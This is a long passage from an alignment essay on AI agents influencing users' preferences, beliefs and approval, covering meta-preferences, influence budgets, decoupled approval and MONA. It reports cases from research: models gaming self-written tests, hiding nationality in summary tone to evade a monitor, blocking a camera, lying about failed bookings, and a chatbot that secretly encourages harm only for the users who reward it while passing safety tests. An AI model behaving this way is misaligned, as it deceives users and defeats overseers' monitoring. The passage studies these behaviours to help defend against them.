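Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes the test, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Taylor's case shows that this isn't inevitable, but few real changes would be as uncontroversial. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. This is reasonable for a conspiracy recommender but less so for a therapy chatbot, which people use partly because they want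 to change.

### Asking people what they want to want

To help Diana without harming Bob, designers need information that the scores leave out. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that they need to know what people want their own preferences to be. They criticise the frozen preference model, penalties for unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives for overlooking that some users welcome what a recommender does to their tastes. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it", they write. Diana may have told her trainer that she would like to become someone who enjoys exercise, whereas Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that their model represents such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change from one state of mind to another.

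Ashton and Franklin distinguish several attitudes that an agent could confuse. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film and wishes they didn't, but may not want to stop enjoying it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them in the future. People also care how their preferences change. Someone who would happily learn to like mushrooms by cooking them may not want an advertiser to give them the same taste. So before an agent tries to change someone's preferences, it needs to know which preferences they want to have and which methods they accept.

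The person has to state these wishes, because behaviour doesn't reveal them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender can't tell from clicks whether a user who falls for clickbait wishes they didn't, so it would almost certainly have to ask. But according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the recommender industry has largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Prediction is the wrong standard here, because a user who wants to give up clickbait but keeps clicking on it has a meta-preference that predicts their behaviour badly, and that mismatch is why they need help.

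Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender forecast how an item would change the user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If a user's viewing suggests a taste for 1970s musicals and the user rejects that inference, the recommender can treat that viewing as an anomaly. But asking permission helps only if the forecast doesn't mislead users. An agent that writes the forecast and is rewarded when users consent has an incentive to make the change sound more attractive than it is.

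Whether an earlier or a later preference should count is harder to settle. When Alice first asked for help, she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her first instruction, it enforces a wish that she may have abandoned for good reasons, but if it follows the latest one, she loses the protection against temptation that she asked for. Meta-preferences show that Alice once wanted to change, but they don't determine which instruction the assistant should follow.

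The agent can influence the answer as well. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. Even well-meant questions can affect people's answers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described the feed they wanted often adopted, edited or reacted against options that the system had proposed. The study recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise earlier answers. Revision makes mistakes easier to correct, but also gives a persuasive agent more chances to influence the answer.

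In an invented extension of Diana's case, she rates her enjoyment of exercise at 2 out of 10 and says she would like it to be 6. Her AI coach loses a point for each point of difference between the two ratings, so its score starts at −4. The coach could raise its score to 0 by coaching her well for several months, or in an afternoon by persuading her that she is fine as she is, so that she lowers her goal to 2.

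Designers can remove the shortcut by protecting the goal instead of the preference. If they fix the goal at 6, the number Diana gave before she met the coach, the score stays at −4 even if the coach talks her out of that goal. The coach can now influence her enjoyment of exercise, but earns reward only for moving it in the direction she chose.

This restores some of the lost help, but it has two drawbacks. Shaming Diana into enjoying exercise would score as well as encouraging her, unless the designers also restrict the coach's methods. And if she injures her knee and sensibly gives up the goal, the coach will keep pushing. For the goal to respond to her injury but not to the coach's persuasion, the designers would have to estimate what she would have wanted to want without the coach.

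That estimate might be easier to make for meta-preferences than for preferences. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable, since a nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change that wish, and they consider it an open question how easily a recommender could. Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist David George, who thinks that people's second-order preferences can still serve as a standard for judging their other preferences, as long as the two don't shift together. A capable agent might well shift both.

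### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much an agent may change a person, whatever the direction. They call this limit and four others meta-preferences, although it is the designers who set them. To measure influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

gap(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

Here θ_t is the person's preferences at step t, and d is some measure of distance. The agent may use a policy only if

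gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

and gap(t) ≤ δ at every step t. B is a total budget for influence, and δ is a cap on each step. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues had a similar idea, a region of "safe shifts" around the way users would change without interference.

Some influence is now possible. If Diana's taste for exercise would otherwise stay at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, a trainer with a budget of 3 could raise it to 0.1 for 30 days. But the formula adds the gap at every step, so a lasting improvement keeps using up the budget. Over 60 days, the trainer could either hold her taste at 0.05 or raise it to 0.1 and let it fall back to 0 after 30 days. A bad influence that wears off quickly can therefore use less of the budget than good therapy that lasts.

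Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as they write it, it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, even if they moved there slowly over many years. To limit speed, designers would have to limit how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to push a centrist user far to the left or far to the right. The user's expected position is still in the centre, so the gap is zero. Designers could avoid this by measuring the distance in each possible outcome and then averaging.

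Even a well-measured budget doesn't determine what the agent uses it for. The agent in Kanwal and Tran's framework maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, which it infers from their behaviour, feedback and language. If making the person easier to please raises the estimate, the agent will use its permitted influence to do so. Protecting preferences as well would remove this incentive, but it would also leave the agent no reason to use the budget to help people change.

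Two of the other limits bear on Bob. One requires that the person not regret what happened, judging by their preferences at the end. Conspiracy-minded Bob would have no regrets, so this limit wouldn't protect him. Another requires that the agent not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this limit rules out the conspiracy content but not Diana's nudges. It can separate the two cases because it uses a fact that neither Bob's scores nor Diana's include.

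The budget's effect also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran let designers choose to suit the context. For an AI tutor, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no intervention. The AI would then use none of its budget if it widened a pupil's tastes as much as a good human tutor would. It would use a lot if it left the pupil unchanged, because the formula counts any distance from the baseline as influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for problems such as addiction. If someone would have stayed addicted without intervention, addiction is the baseline, and every step of their recovery counts against the budget.

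## Why does protecting preferences differ from protecting beliefs?

Designers who treat belief and preference as separate variables rely on the fact that a belief, such as a conspiracy theory, can be false, while a preference, such as a taste for exercise, can't.

### What beliefs and preferences answer to

Preferences and beliefs differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list and beliefs are like the record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a belief as true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and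 a desire as satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants.

Suppose the traveller in the train example expects and wants to arrive on time, but arrives late. Her late arrival shows that her belief was false, but not that she should have wanted something else. A designer who knows how often the train runs late can reward the assistant for bringing her belief B closer to the true figure of 0.8. To do the same for her preference P, the designer would need a correct value for how much she ought to care about punctuality, which facts about the train don't provide.

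Philosophers disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) finds little sign of a consensus. According to *A State of Besire* (2021), Michael Smith explains it by how states of mind behave, since a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist. Sergio Tenenbaum instead explains it by the different aims appropriate to reasoning about what is true and reasoning about what to do. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) also defends a normative account, which concerns what ought to match what. Milliken would drop the metaphor because he thinks it misses the complexity of what beliefs and desires do (*In a Fitter Direction*, 2008).

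Designers need a normative account of the difference between beliefs and desires. Smith's account would let them sort states of mind by showing people contrary evidence and seeing which ones change, but it would classify stubborn beliefs as desires. For instance, in the conspiracy trials by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, most participants kept believing the theory after an AI had argued against it. On a normative account, their remaining confidence is still belief, and mistaken belief if the theory is false, which justifies rewarding an agent for correcting it.

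Preferences could still be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie the view that to want something is for it to appear good to you, and appearances can mislead. If they are right, there may be a fact about how much punctuality matters. But the designer would have to know that fact and get users to accept it, so the practical argument only requires that there be no agreed standard. Where people largely agree, for instance that an agent shouldn't give anyone a craving for heroin, designers can write a penalty instead of declaring anything delicate. Farquhar and colleagues listed users' beliefs and preferences together among the variables with no well-defined ranking, which seems right for political opinions but not for a belief about a train.

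### Final and derived preferences

Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* sets out the standard "Humean" view that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire. In the travel example, B×P is likewise zero when P is zero, however sure the traveller is that the train will be on time. Much of what people want also depends on what they believe.

A final preference is for something a person values for its own sake. A derived preference is for something they value because they believe it will bring about, or count as an instance of, something else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind intrinsic desires and the second kind instrumental or realizer desires. According to its account, a rational person's derived preference grows with the strength of the final preference behind it and with how useful the means appears. In the simplest case, its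 strength is the product of the two.

In an invented example, Omar values a good night's sleep at 10 and believes that a herbal supplement raises his chance of one by 0.4. He therefore values the supplement at 4 and, because it costs him 1 a night, rates his assistant 3 for ordering it. The assistant then learns that the supplement does nothing and that a cool bedroom raises the chance by 0.5. If it tells him this, he will cancel the order, cool the room and rate the assistant 5. If it instead tells him that the supplement raises the chance by 0.9, he will keep buying it and rate the assistant 8.

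| What the assistant does | Nothing protected | Beliefs protected | All preferences protected | Only the final preference protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ordering, says nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tells the truth | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Exaggerates | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

When the designers protect Omar's beliefs, they also freeze the preferences that derive from them. They score telling him the truth as if he had gone on believing in the supplement, wanting it and paying for it. The same happens if they leave his beliefs unprotected but protect every preference, including the one for the supplement. If they protect only how much he values sleep, the assistant earns credit for telling him the truth, because his new preferences come from better information about how to get the sleep he wanted all along.

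But the assistant then gets even more reward by exaggerating. A false belief produces a derived preference in the same way as a true one, so Omar values sleep at 10 in both cases. Designers who protect only final preferences therefore have to deal with lying separately, for example by scoring beliefs for accuracy. They can't instead protect beliefs and score preferences for correctness, because there is no agreed standard for correct preferences.

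It is often hard to tell which preferences are final. In an earlier variant of the example, trusting the train led the traveller to care more about punctuality. She probably still valued it only as a means to something else, such as getting to a meeting, and more of her day now depended on the train. If so, designers who protected P were protecting a derived preference, and they denied the agent 2.4 points of credit for an ordinary effect of good information. Protecting how much she values the meeting instead would give the agent the full 12.4 points for informing her, but also the full 17 for lying to her.

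A person may want to attend a meeting only to keep her job, which makes that preference a derived one. Some preferences are both final and derived, like that of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The further back designers look for a final preference, the more kinds of information and lies they leave the agent free to use.

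Reasoning may even change what people value for its own sake. Smith suggests that people who believe they would want to give money to the world's poor if they were rational will tend to acquire an intrinsic desire to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that such thoughts can produce a new desire but finds Smith's claim hard to evaluate. If Smith is right, an agent whose objective protects final preferences gets no more credit for changing them through a sound moral argument than through an advertising campaign.

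### Telling the two apart

Designers who want to protect P and leave B open need to know which of the two has changed, and they can't tell from ratings. With the standard seat, a traveller whom the assistant has informed (B = 0.8, P = 10) and a traveller whose taste it has reshaped (B = 0.5, P = 16) both give a rating of 10. Designers who mistake learning for a change of taste will remove the credit and score informing at 7, while those who mistake a change of taste for learning will leave the score for reshaping at 10. Designers who made both mistakes would reward the assistant for reshaping a traveller's taste and not for informing her.

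Choices raise the same problem, which decision theorists study under the name of state-dependent utility. The name refers to the possibility that a thing is worth more to someone in some circumstances than in others. In the standard theory, a person picks the option x with the highest value of

Σ_s p(s) × u(x, s)

where p(s) is how likely they think state s is, and u(x, s) is what x is worth to them in that state. Now take any other set of probabilities q(s) that rules out the same states, and multiply each u(x, s) by p(s)/q(s). The sum stays the same for every option, so the person's choices stay the same too. One observer can describe a confident traveller with moderate tastes, another can describe a doubtful traveller with strong ones, and none of her choices will show which of them is right.

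The usual way out is to assume that some prize, such as money, is worth the same whatever happens. If the traveller would pay up to £8 for a ticket that returns £10 when the train is punctual, then B = 0.8. But suppose a late train would force her to take a taxi, so that a pound is worth twice as much to her in that case. She would then pay only

10 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = £6.67

and the designers would wrongly conclude that B is about 0.67. They could simply ask her how likely she thinks a delay is, as most experiments on belief do. That works if she answers sincerely and the assistant has no influence over the answer.

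Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and everything else between wanting and acting. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out what the person wants, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. An AI that has to act on this evidence has no safe policy either, because any policy it chooses is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

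Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they do.
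- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior is also about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones because they have to include a lot of detail about human bias. These comparisons depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what makes one reasonable.

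In one of their examples, a poker player with a full house decides to call. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, judging by how confidently he is playing, that he holds the four tens that would beat her. Both explanations fit the same action, but they give her opposite preferences and opposite beliefs about who will win.

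It would help to watch her play a hand in which she knew her opponent's cards, because we would then know what she believed. Designers could do something similar by taking the traveller's rating after the train has arrived on time. By then she is certain that it was on time, so the rating is S + P, which is 12 if her taste is 10 and 18 if it is 16. But this assumes that arriving on time didn't change her taste. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. They think people constantly make such assumptions about each other, and that this is why people's judgements so often agree.

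An agent in training can exploit the assumption that tastes don't change within a single conversation. Designers who assume this would count every change in the rating as a change of belief. That may be accurate for the conversations they studied, but an assistant that learned to change tastes in ten minutes would get full credit for doing so, and training would reinforce that behavior.

The same ambiguity affects the meaning of manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour an AI has altered by propaganda or, in the extreme case, by drugs or brain surgery. The person may have new preferences and pursue them rationally, or the AI may have overridden preferences that remain unchanged. Both explanations fit everything the person does. If designers adopt the second, they can measure the harm by how badly the new behaviour serves the old preferences, and Bob's conversion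 becomes the same kind of wrong as a lie to Omar. But the formalism has no natural baseline, so failing to make people perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. An AI that serves those fixed preferences then has a reason to take decisions away from anyone who pursues them badly.

### When one experience changes both

Some states of mind seem to be both belief and preference. Someone who thinks a train is unacceptably unreliable has a view about how often it is late and how much lateness to put up with. Philosophers call a single state with both directions of fit a "besire". *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* discusses the claim that moral beliefs are besires, and replies that only an attitude's dominant direction of fit is responsible for its character and function. *Direction of Fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a handshaking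 robot with one adjustable setting. At one extreme the robot revises its expectation to match the other person's grip, and at the other it forces the handshake to match its expectation. The robot could presumably also work at settings in between, with an expectation that is partly like a belief and partly like a desire.

Designers can often split a state that mixes belief and preference. If a traveller thinks that one train in five runs late and that this is too many, they can score her estimate for accuracy and protect her view that it is too many. Other states are harder to split. Two people can agree about everything a man has done and still disagree about whether he is cruel, and it isn't obvious which part of that disagreement is about facts. David Lewis's work gives designers at least a technical reason to keep trying. He argued that a rational person's desires can't be the same as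 their beliefs about what is good, because standard decision theory has people revise the two in different ways, so equating them leads to inconsistency. Other philosophers have defended versions of the view that desires are beliefs about what is good, which they think avoid his result.

When someone comes to like something through experience, it can be hard to tell whether her taste changed or she was wrong about it from the start. Suppose a woman expects to enjoy olives at 3 out of 10 and, after an assistant has put them in a month of recipes, enjoys them at 7. If she would have enjoyed the first olive at 7, the assistant corrected a false belief she had about herself. If she enjoyed the first at 3 and the thirtieth at 7, her taste changed. Designers who protect preferences should credit the assistant for the correction but not for the change of taste, and they could find out which it was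 by asking her after the first olive. This would be harder with wine or music, because learning what to notice is part of how people come to enjoy them.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that have no such test. Some teach people what something is like in a way no description could, and some also change what people care about most. Having a child can do both. Beforehand, a person can't know what being a parent would be like for them, and afterwards they judge it by preferences they formed by becoming a parent.

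Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to have a child, and the designers have protected her final preferences. To score the advice to have one, they must estimate how she would rate life as a parent if she knew what a parent knows but had the preferences she would have had without the child. If loving the child is part of knowing what parenthood is like, nobody could have both that knowledge and those preferences, so there is no correct score. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. That is a preference about one's own preferences, so an agent could influence it, just as Diana's coach could talk her out of her goal.

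### One variable for the whole mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups beliefs, preferences and emotions together as "cognitive states". Carroll, Foote and colleagues don't deny that these differ. They find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when the person has only learned something, and debatable when the person has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another. But they think existing methods for learning what people want can't separate beliefs, preferences and emotions. Most of these methods assume that people are well informed and choose well apart from random mistakes. With such a method, a weak chess player may appear to be trying to lose, or people may appear to prefer a chatbot that flatters them. So the researchers define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from that person at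 that moment.

Designers who protect the whole cognitive state don't have to work out whether the traveller's rating rose because she learned something or because her taste changed. The assistant can't benefit from a mistake about this, and it can't switch to influencing something that is neither a belief nor a preference, such as her mood.

The drawback of combining beliefs and preferences in a single variable is that the agent gets no reward for informing the person, just as when designers protect beliefs alone. Designers also can't write some useful objectives, such as one Carroll, Foote and colleagues mention: judging each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. To calculate this, designers have to replace the person's beliefs in the model while leaving their preferences unchanged, which they can't do with a single variable.

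For example, suppose the traveller could take a coach instead, which she values at 8. She takes whichever looks better to her, and the designers score her choice using the train's true record. The seat is worth 2 and her taste is 10, as before.

| True chance of punctuality | Say nothing (B = 0.5) | Inform her | Lie (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | coach, 8 | train, 10 | train, 10 |
| 0.3 | coach, 8 | coach, 8 | train, 5 |

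The assistant now earns credit when informing her leads to a better choice and loses credit when lying to her leads to a worse one. A lie that happens to produce the right choice still scores as well as the truth. The designers must also know the truth, which is feasible for a question about one train. To judge a whole life, they would need something like the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues note would have to be omniscient.

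Whether to protect beliefs and preferences as one variable or two should depend on how well designers can measure beliefs for the task. An assistant that books trains deals with a few checkable beliefs, so its designers can separate beliefs from preferences. Over months with a companion chatbot, a user's moods, opinions and wishes are likely to shift together, and any division the designers made would be mostly guesswork. A single protected variable is safer in that case, though it stops the chatbot from helping in many ways.

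### What published rules restrict

Regulators and AI companies have mostly done something else. They restrict the means by which an AI may influence people, whichever variable it changes.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The prohibition applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The final article has the same main elements as the version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) quote in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*.

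This article bans certain means of influence, subject to a test of their results. A system may still change both beliefs and preferences by fair means. The comparison with what the person would otherwise have decided resembles a default, but it concerns a decision rather than a state of mind. Protection only removes the agent's incentive, whereas the article can also cover distortion that is an effect of the technique but not its objective.

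The Act protects beliefs through the words "informed decision", which Franklin and colleagues define partly by comprehension and accurate information. They object that it doesn't protect preferences in a comparable way. An AI could change what people like today and affect their behaviour only much later, without having distorted any decision at the time. They therefore want the Act to prohibit systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. That might close the gap, but regulators would then have to say when a changed preference is a distorted one. They can judge beliefs by accuracy, but for preferences they would probably have to go back to judging how the person was influenced, such as whether the influence was covert. Franklin and colleagues admit that covertness is an imperfect guide, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated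 by it.

OpenAI treats beliefs and preferences much as the argument from direction of fit recommends, holding its models to a standard of truth about facts and asking mainly for restraint about what people should want. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. In August 2026 the company also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*). *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

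OpenAI says that in training it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. This removes one reason to change people's tastes, but it doesn't protect those tastes. If the company measured benefit by users' ratings, a model could still raise its score by making users easier to please. The *Model Spec* doesn't establish whether OpenAI protects any variable in training, because it describes intended behaviour and leaves out the details of how the company produces it.

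In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally favours cultivating good values and judgement in its model, Claude, over imposing strict rules. It also wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, which restrict the means Claude can use to influence people. The requirement that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour comes closer to singling out a variable to protect. But it forbids undermining oversight without removing any reward for doing so, and it protects the overseers' control of the model, which has more to do with approval and reward inputs than with what users believe or like.

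## What happens when approval is protected?

People tell an agent what they want mainly through approval, but the agent can also corrupt it. In the travel example, holding approval fixed removed the reward for a better seat along with the reward for lying.

Designers who want to protect approval usually let it vary with the action being judged and cut only some of the routes by which the agent could corrupt it. Decoupled approval cuts the route from the action an agent takes to the rating it learns from. MONA cuts the route from an action to the ratings of later actions. Neither stops an answer from influencing the person rating it, which is how flattery works.

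### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an agent that a supervisor rates at every step. The rating reflects the supervisor's view of the whole action, including its later consequences, so the agent can choose the highest-rated action without planning ahead. In the ordinary version of this training, the supervisor rates the action the agent took, and the agent learns from whatever number reaches it. If the action also inflates that number, the agent learns to repeat it.

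Under decoupled approval, each step goes like this:

1. The agent draws an action from its current policy and takes it.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the supervisor about that one.
3. The supervisor rates the action in the question. The action that the agent took may corrupt this rating on its way back.
4. The agent becomes more or less likely to choose the action it asked about, depending on the rating it receives. It learns nothing from this rating about the action it took.

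Uesato and colleagues compare this with a supervisor who must approve each proposal before the agent carries it out. Tampering can't inflate its own rating if it hasn't happened yet. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the agent wait for an answer.

One of their examples has two actions. The supervisor gives the desired action a rating of 1 and the corrupting action a rating of 0, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. An ordinary agent therefore receives 1 for the desired action and 10 for the corrupting one. A decoupled agent that is equally likely to choose either action receives these ratings:

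| Action taken | Asks about the desired action | Asks about the corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupting | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The extra 10 arrives half the time whichever question the agent asks. This makes the averages too high, but they still differ by 1, as the supervisor's true ratings do, so the agent shifts towards the desired action.

The same cancellation happens with any number of actions. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust the policy by the rating multiplied by ∇log π(k). Here k is the action in the question, π(k) is the probability that the policy chooses it, and ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. If the true rating is δ(k) and corruption adds c, the average adjustment is

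E[ (δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k) ] = E[ δ(k) ∇log π(k) ] + E[c] × E[ ∇log π(k) ]

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. Its second factor is zero:

E[ ∇log π(k) ] = Σ π(k) ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to 1, so no adjustment can make every action more likely. Giving every question the same bonus has no effect on average, although it makes individual adjustments noisier.

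The independence is easy to lose. Uesato and colleagues also applied decoupling to Q-learning, where the basic version often failed on the two-action example. The policy changes during training, and whenever it favours the corrupting action, the agent both takes that action and asks about it more often. Questions about the corrupting action therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings. The remedy is to make smaller adjustments for questions the agent was more likely to ask. With this correction, the agent favoured the desired action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none for an ordinary approval agent.

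### Collecting apples near the blocks

Uesato and colleagues then tested larger agents in a three-dimensional game called Unlock Door. The agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the game. The agent receives feedback through pairs of movable blocks, and the distance between the blocks in each pair encodes a number. The agent can therefore change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read was ever wrong by more than 10.

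| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, true reward supplied directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often, so its tampering may have been accidental.

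Ordinary approval agents achieved much of the improvement without decoupling. They didn't plan ahead, so they had no reason to look for blocks, but they tampered with the ones they came across while collecting apples, then went back to the apples. How much short-sightedness alone reduces tampering depends on whether the agent's normal route passes an opportunity to tamper. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this game.

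The game also made the supervisor's job unusually easy. The ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true reward, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The agents could corrupt the rating the network sent, but they could not change how the network produced its ratings.

### When the corruption favours one answer

The proof assumes that corruption affects all questions equally. A joke that puts a supervisor in a good mood might come close to this, if it raises all her ratings by the same amount. Persuading her that one particular answer is excellent violates the assumption, because it raises only that answer's rating. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

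Suppose the corrupting action in the table is instead a flattering one. The supervisor would normally rate it 0, but she rates it 10 once the agent has taken it. Her rating of the honest action stays at 1.

| Action taken | Asks about the honest action | Asks about the flattering action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 5 |

The agent now learns to flatter, even though it drew the two actions independently. This depends on how often it flatters at the start. If it takes the flattering action with probability p, questions about flattery return an average of 10p, so training encourages flattery when p is above 0.1 and discourages it when p is below. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may be safe more generally if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. A language model that already tends to flatter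 people could start above the threshold.

Chatbots raise a more basic problem. Describing a plan to throw a block doesn't move the block, but a rater has to read a flattering answer in order to rate it, and reading it flatters her. This happens even if the agent sends a different answer to the user. In the notation above, the flattery raises δ(k), her actual judgement, and leaves c at zero. Decoupled approval trains the agent to maximise δ(k), on the assumption that the supervisor judges accurately.

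### Approving one step at a time

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores an action a in situation s as

score(a) = r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that actually follow in place of A. It can therefore reinforce an early step that makes a later evaluation easier to fool, even if the overseer saw no merit in that step.

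Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. The first two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then code that had to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

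In a loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters invented data in which cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always predicted it. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor checking its summaries for nationality found almost nothing. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to decide based on the tone. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

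The remaining setting is a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. An agent that already always blocked the camera when MONA training began learned to stop, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as prevent it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between the two kinds of agent and introduced learned approval signals to begin studying how the choice of signal affects MONA's guarantees.

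The protection disappears if approval depends on what the action led to. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used that model's score as the approval. The model in training soon went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model also responded to tone. Forecasts can cause the same problem if the forecaster sees more than the overseer does. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

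Even with a good forecast, an action can still influence its own approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the rater think its action will turn out well. They also say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because a sycophantic answer is rewarded in a single step.

### Training on users' ratings

Williams and colleagues, whose booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings, also trained a therapy chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and they gave high ratings when they got it. The chatbot started as a safety-trained version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and it began encouraging these users within a few rounds of training.

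It did so even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. In that case the chatbot learned to recognise those users from information about their characters, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The experimenters mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

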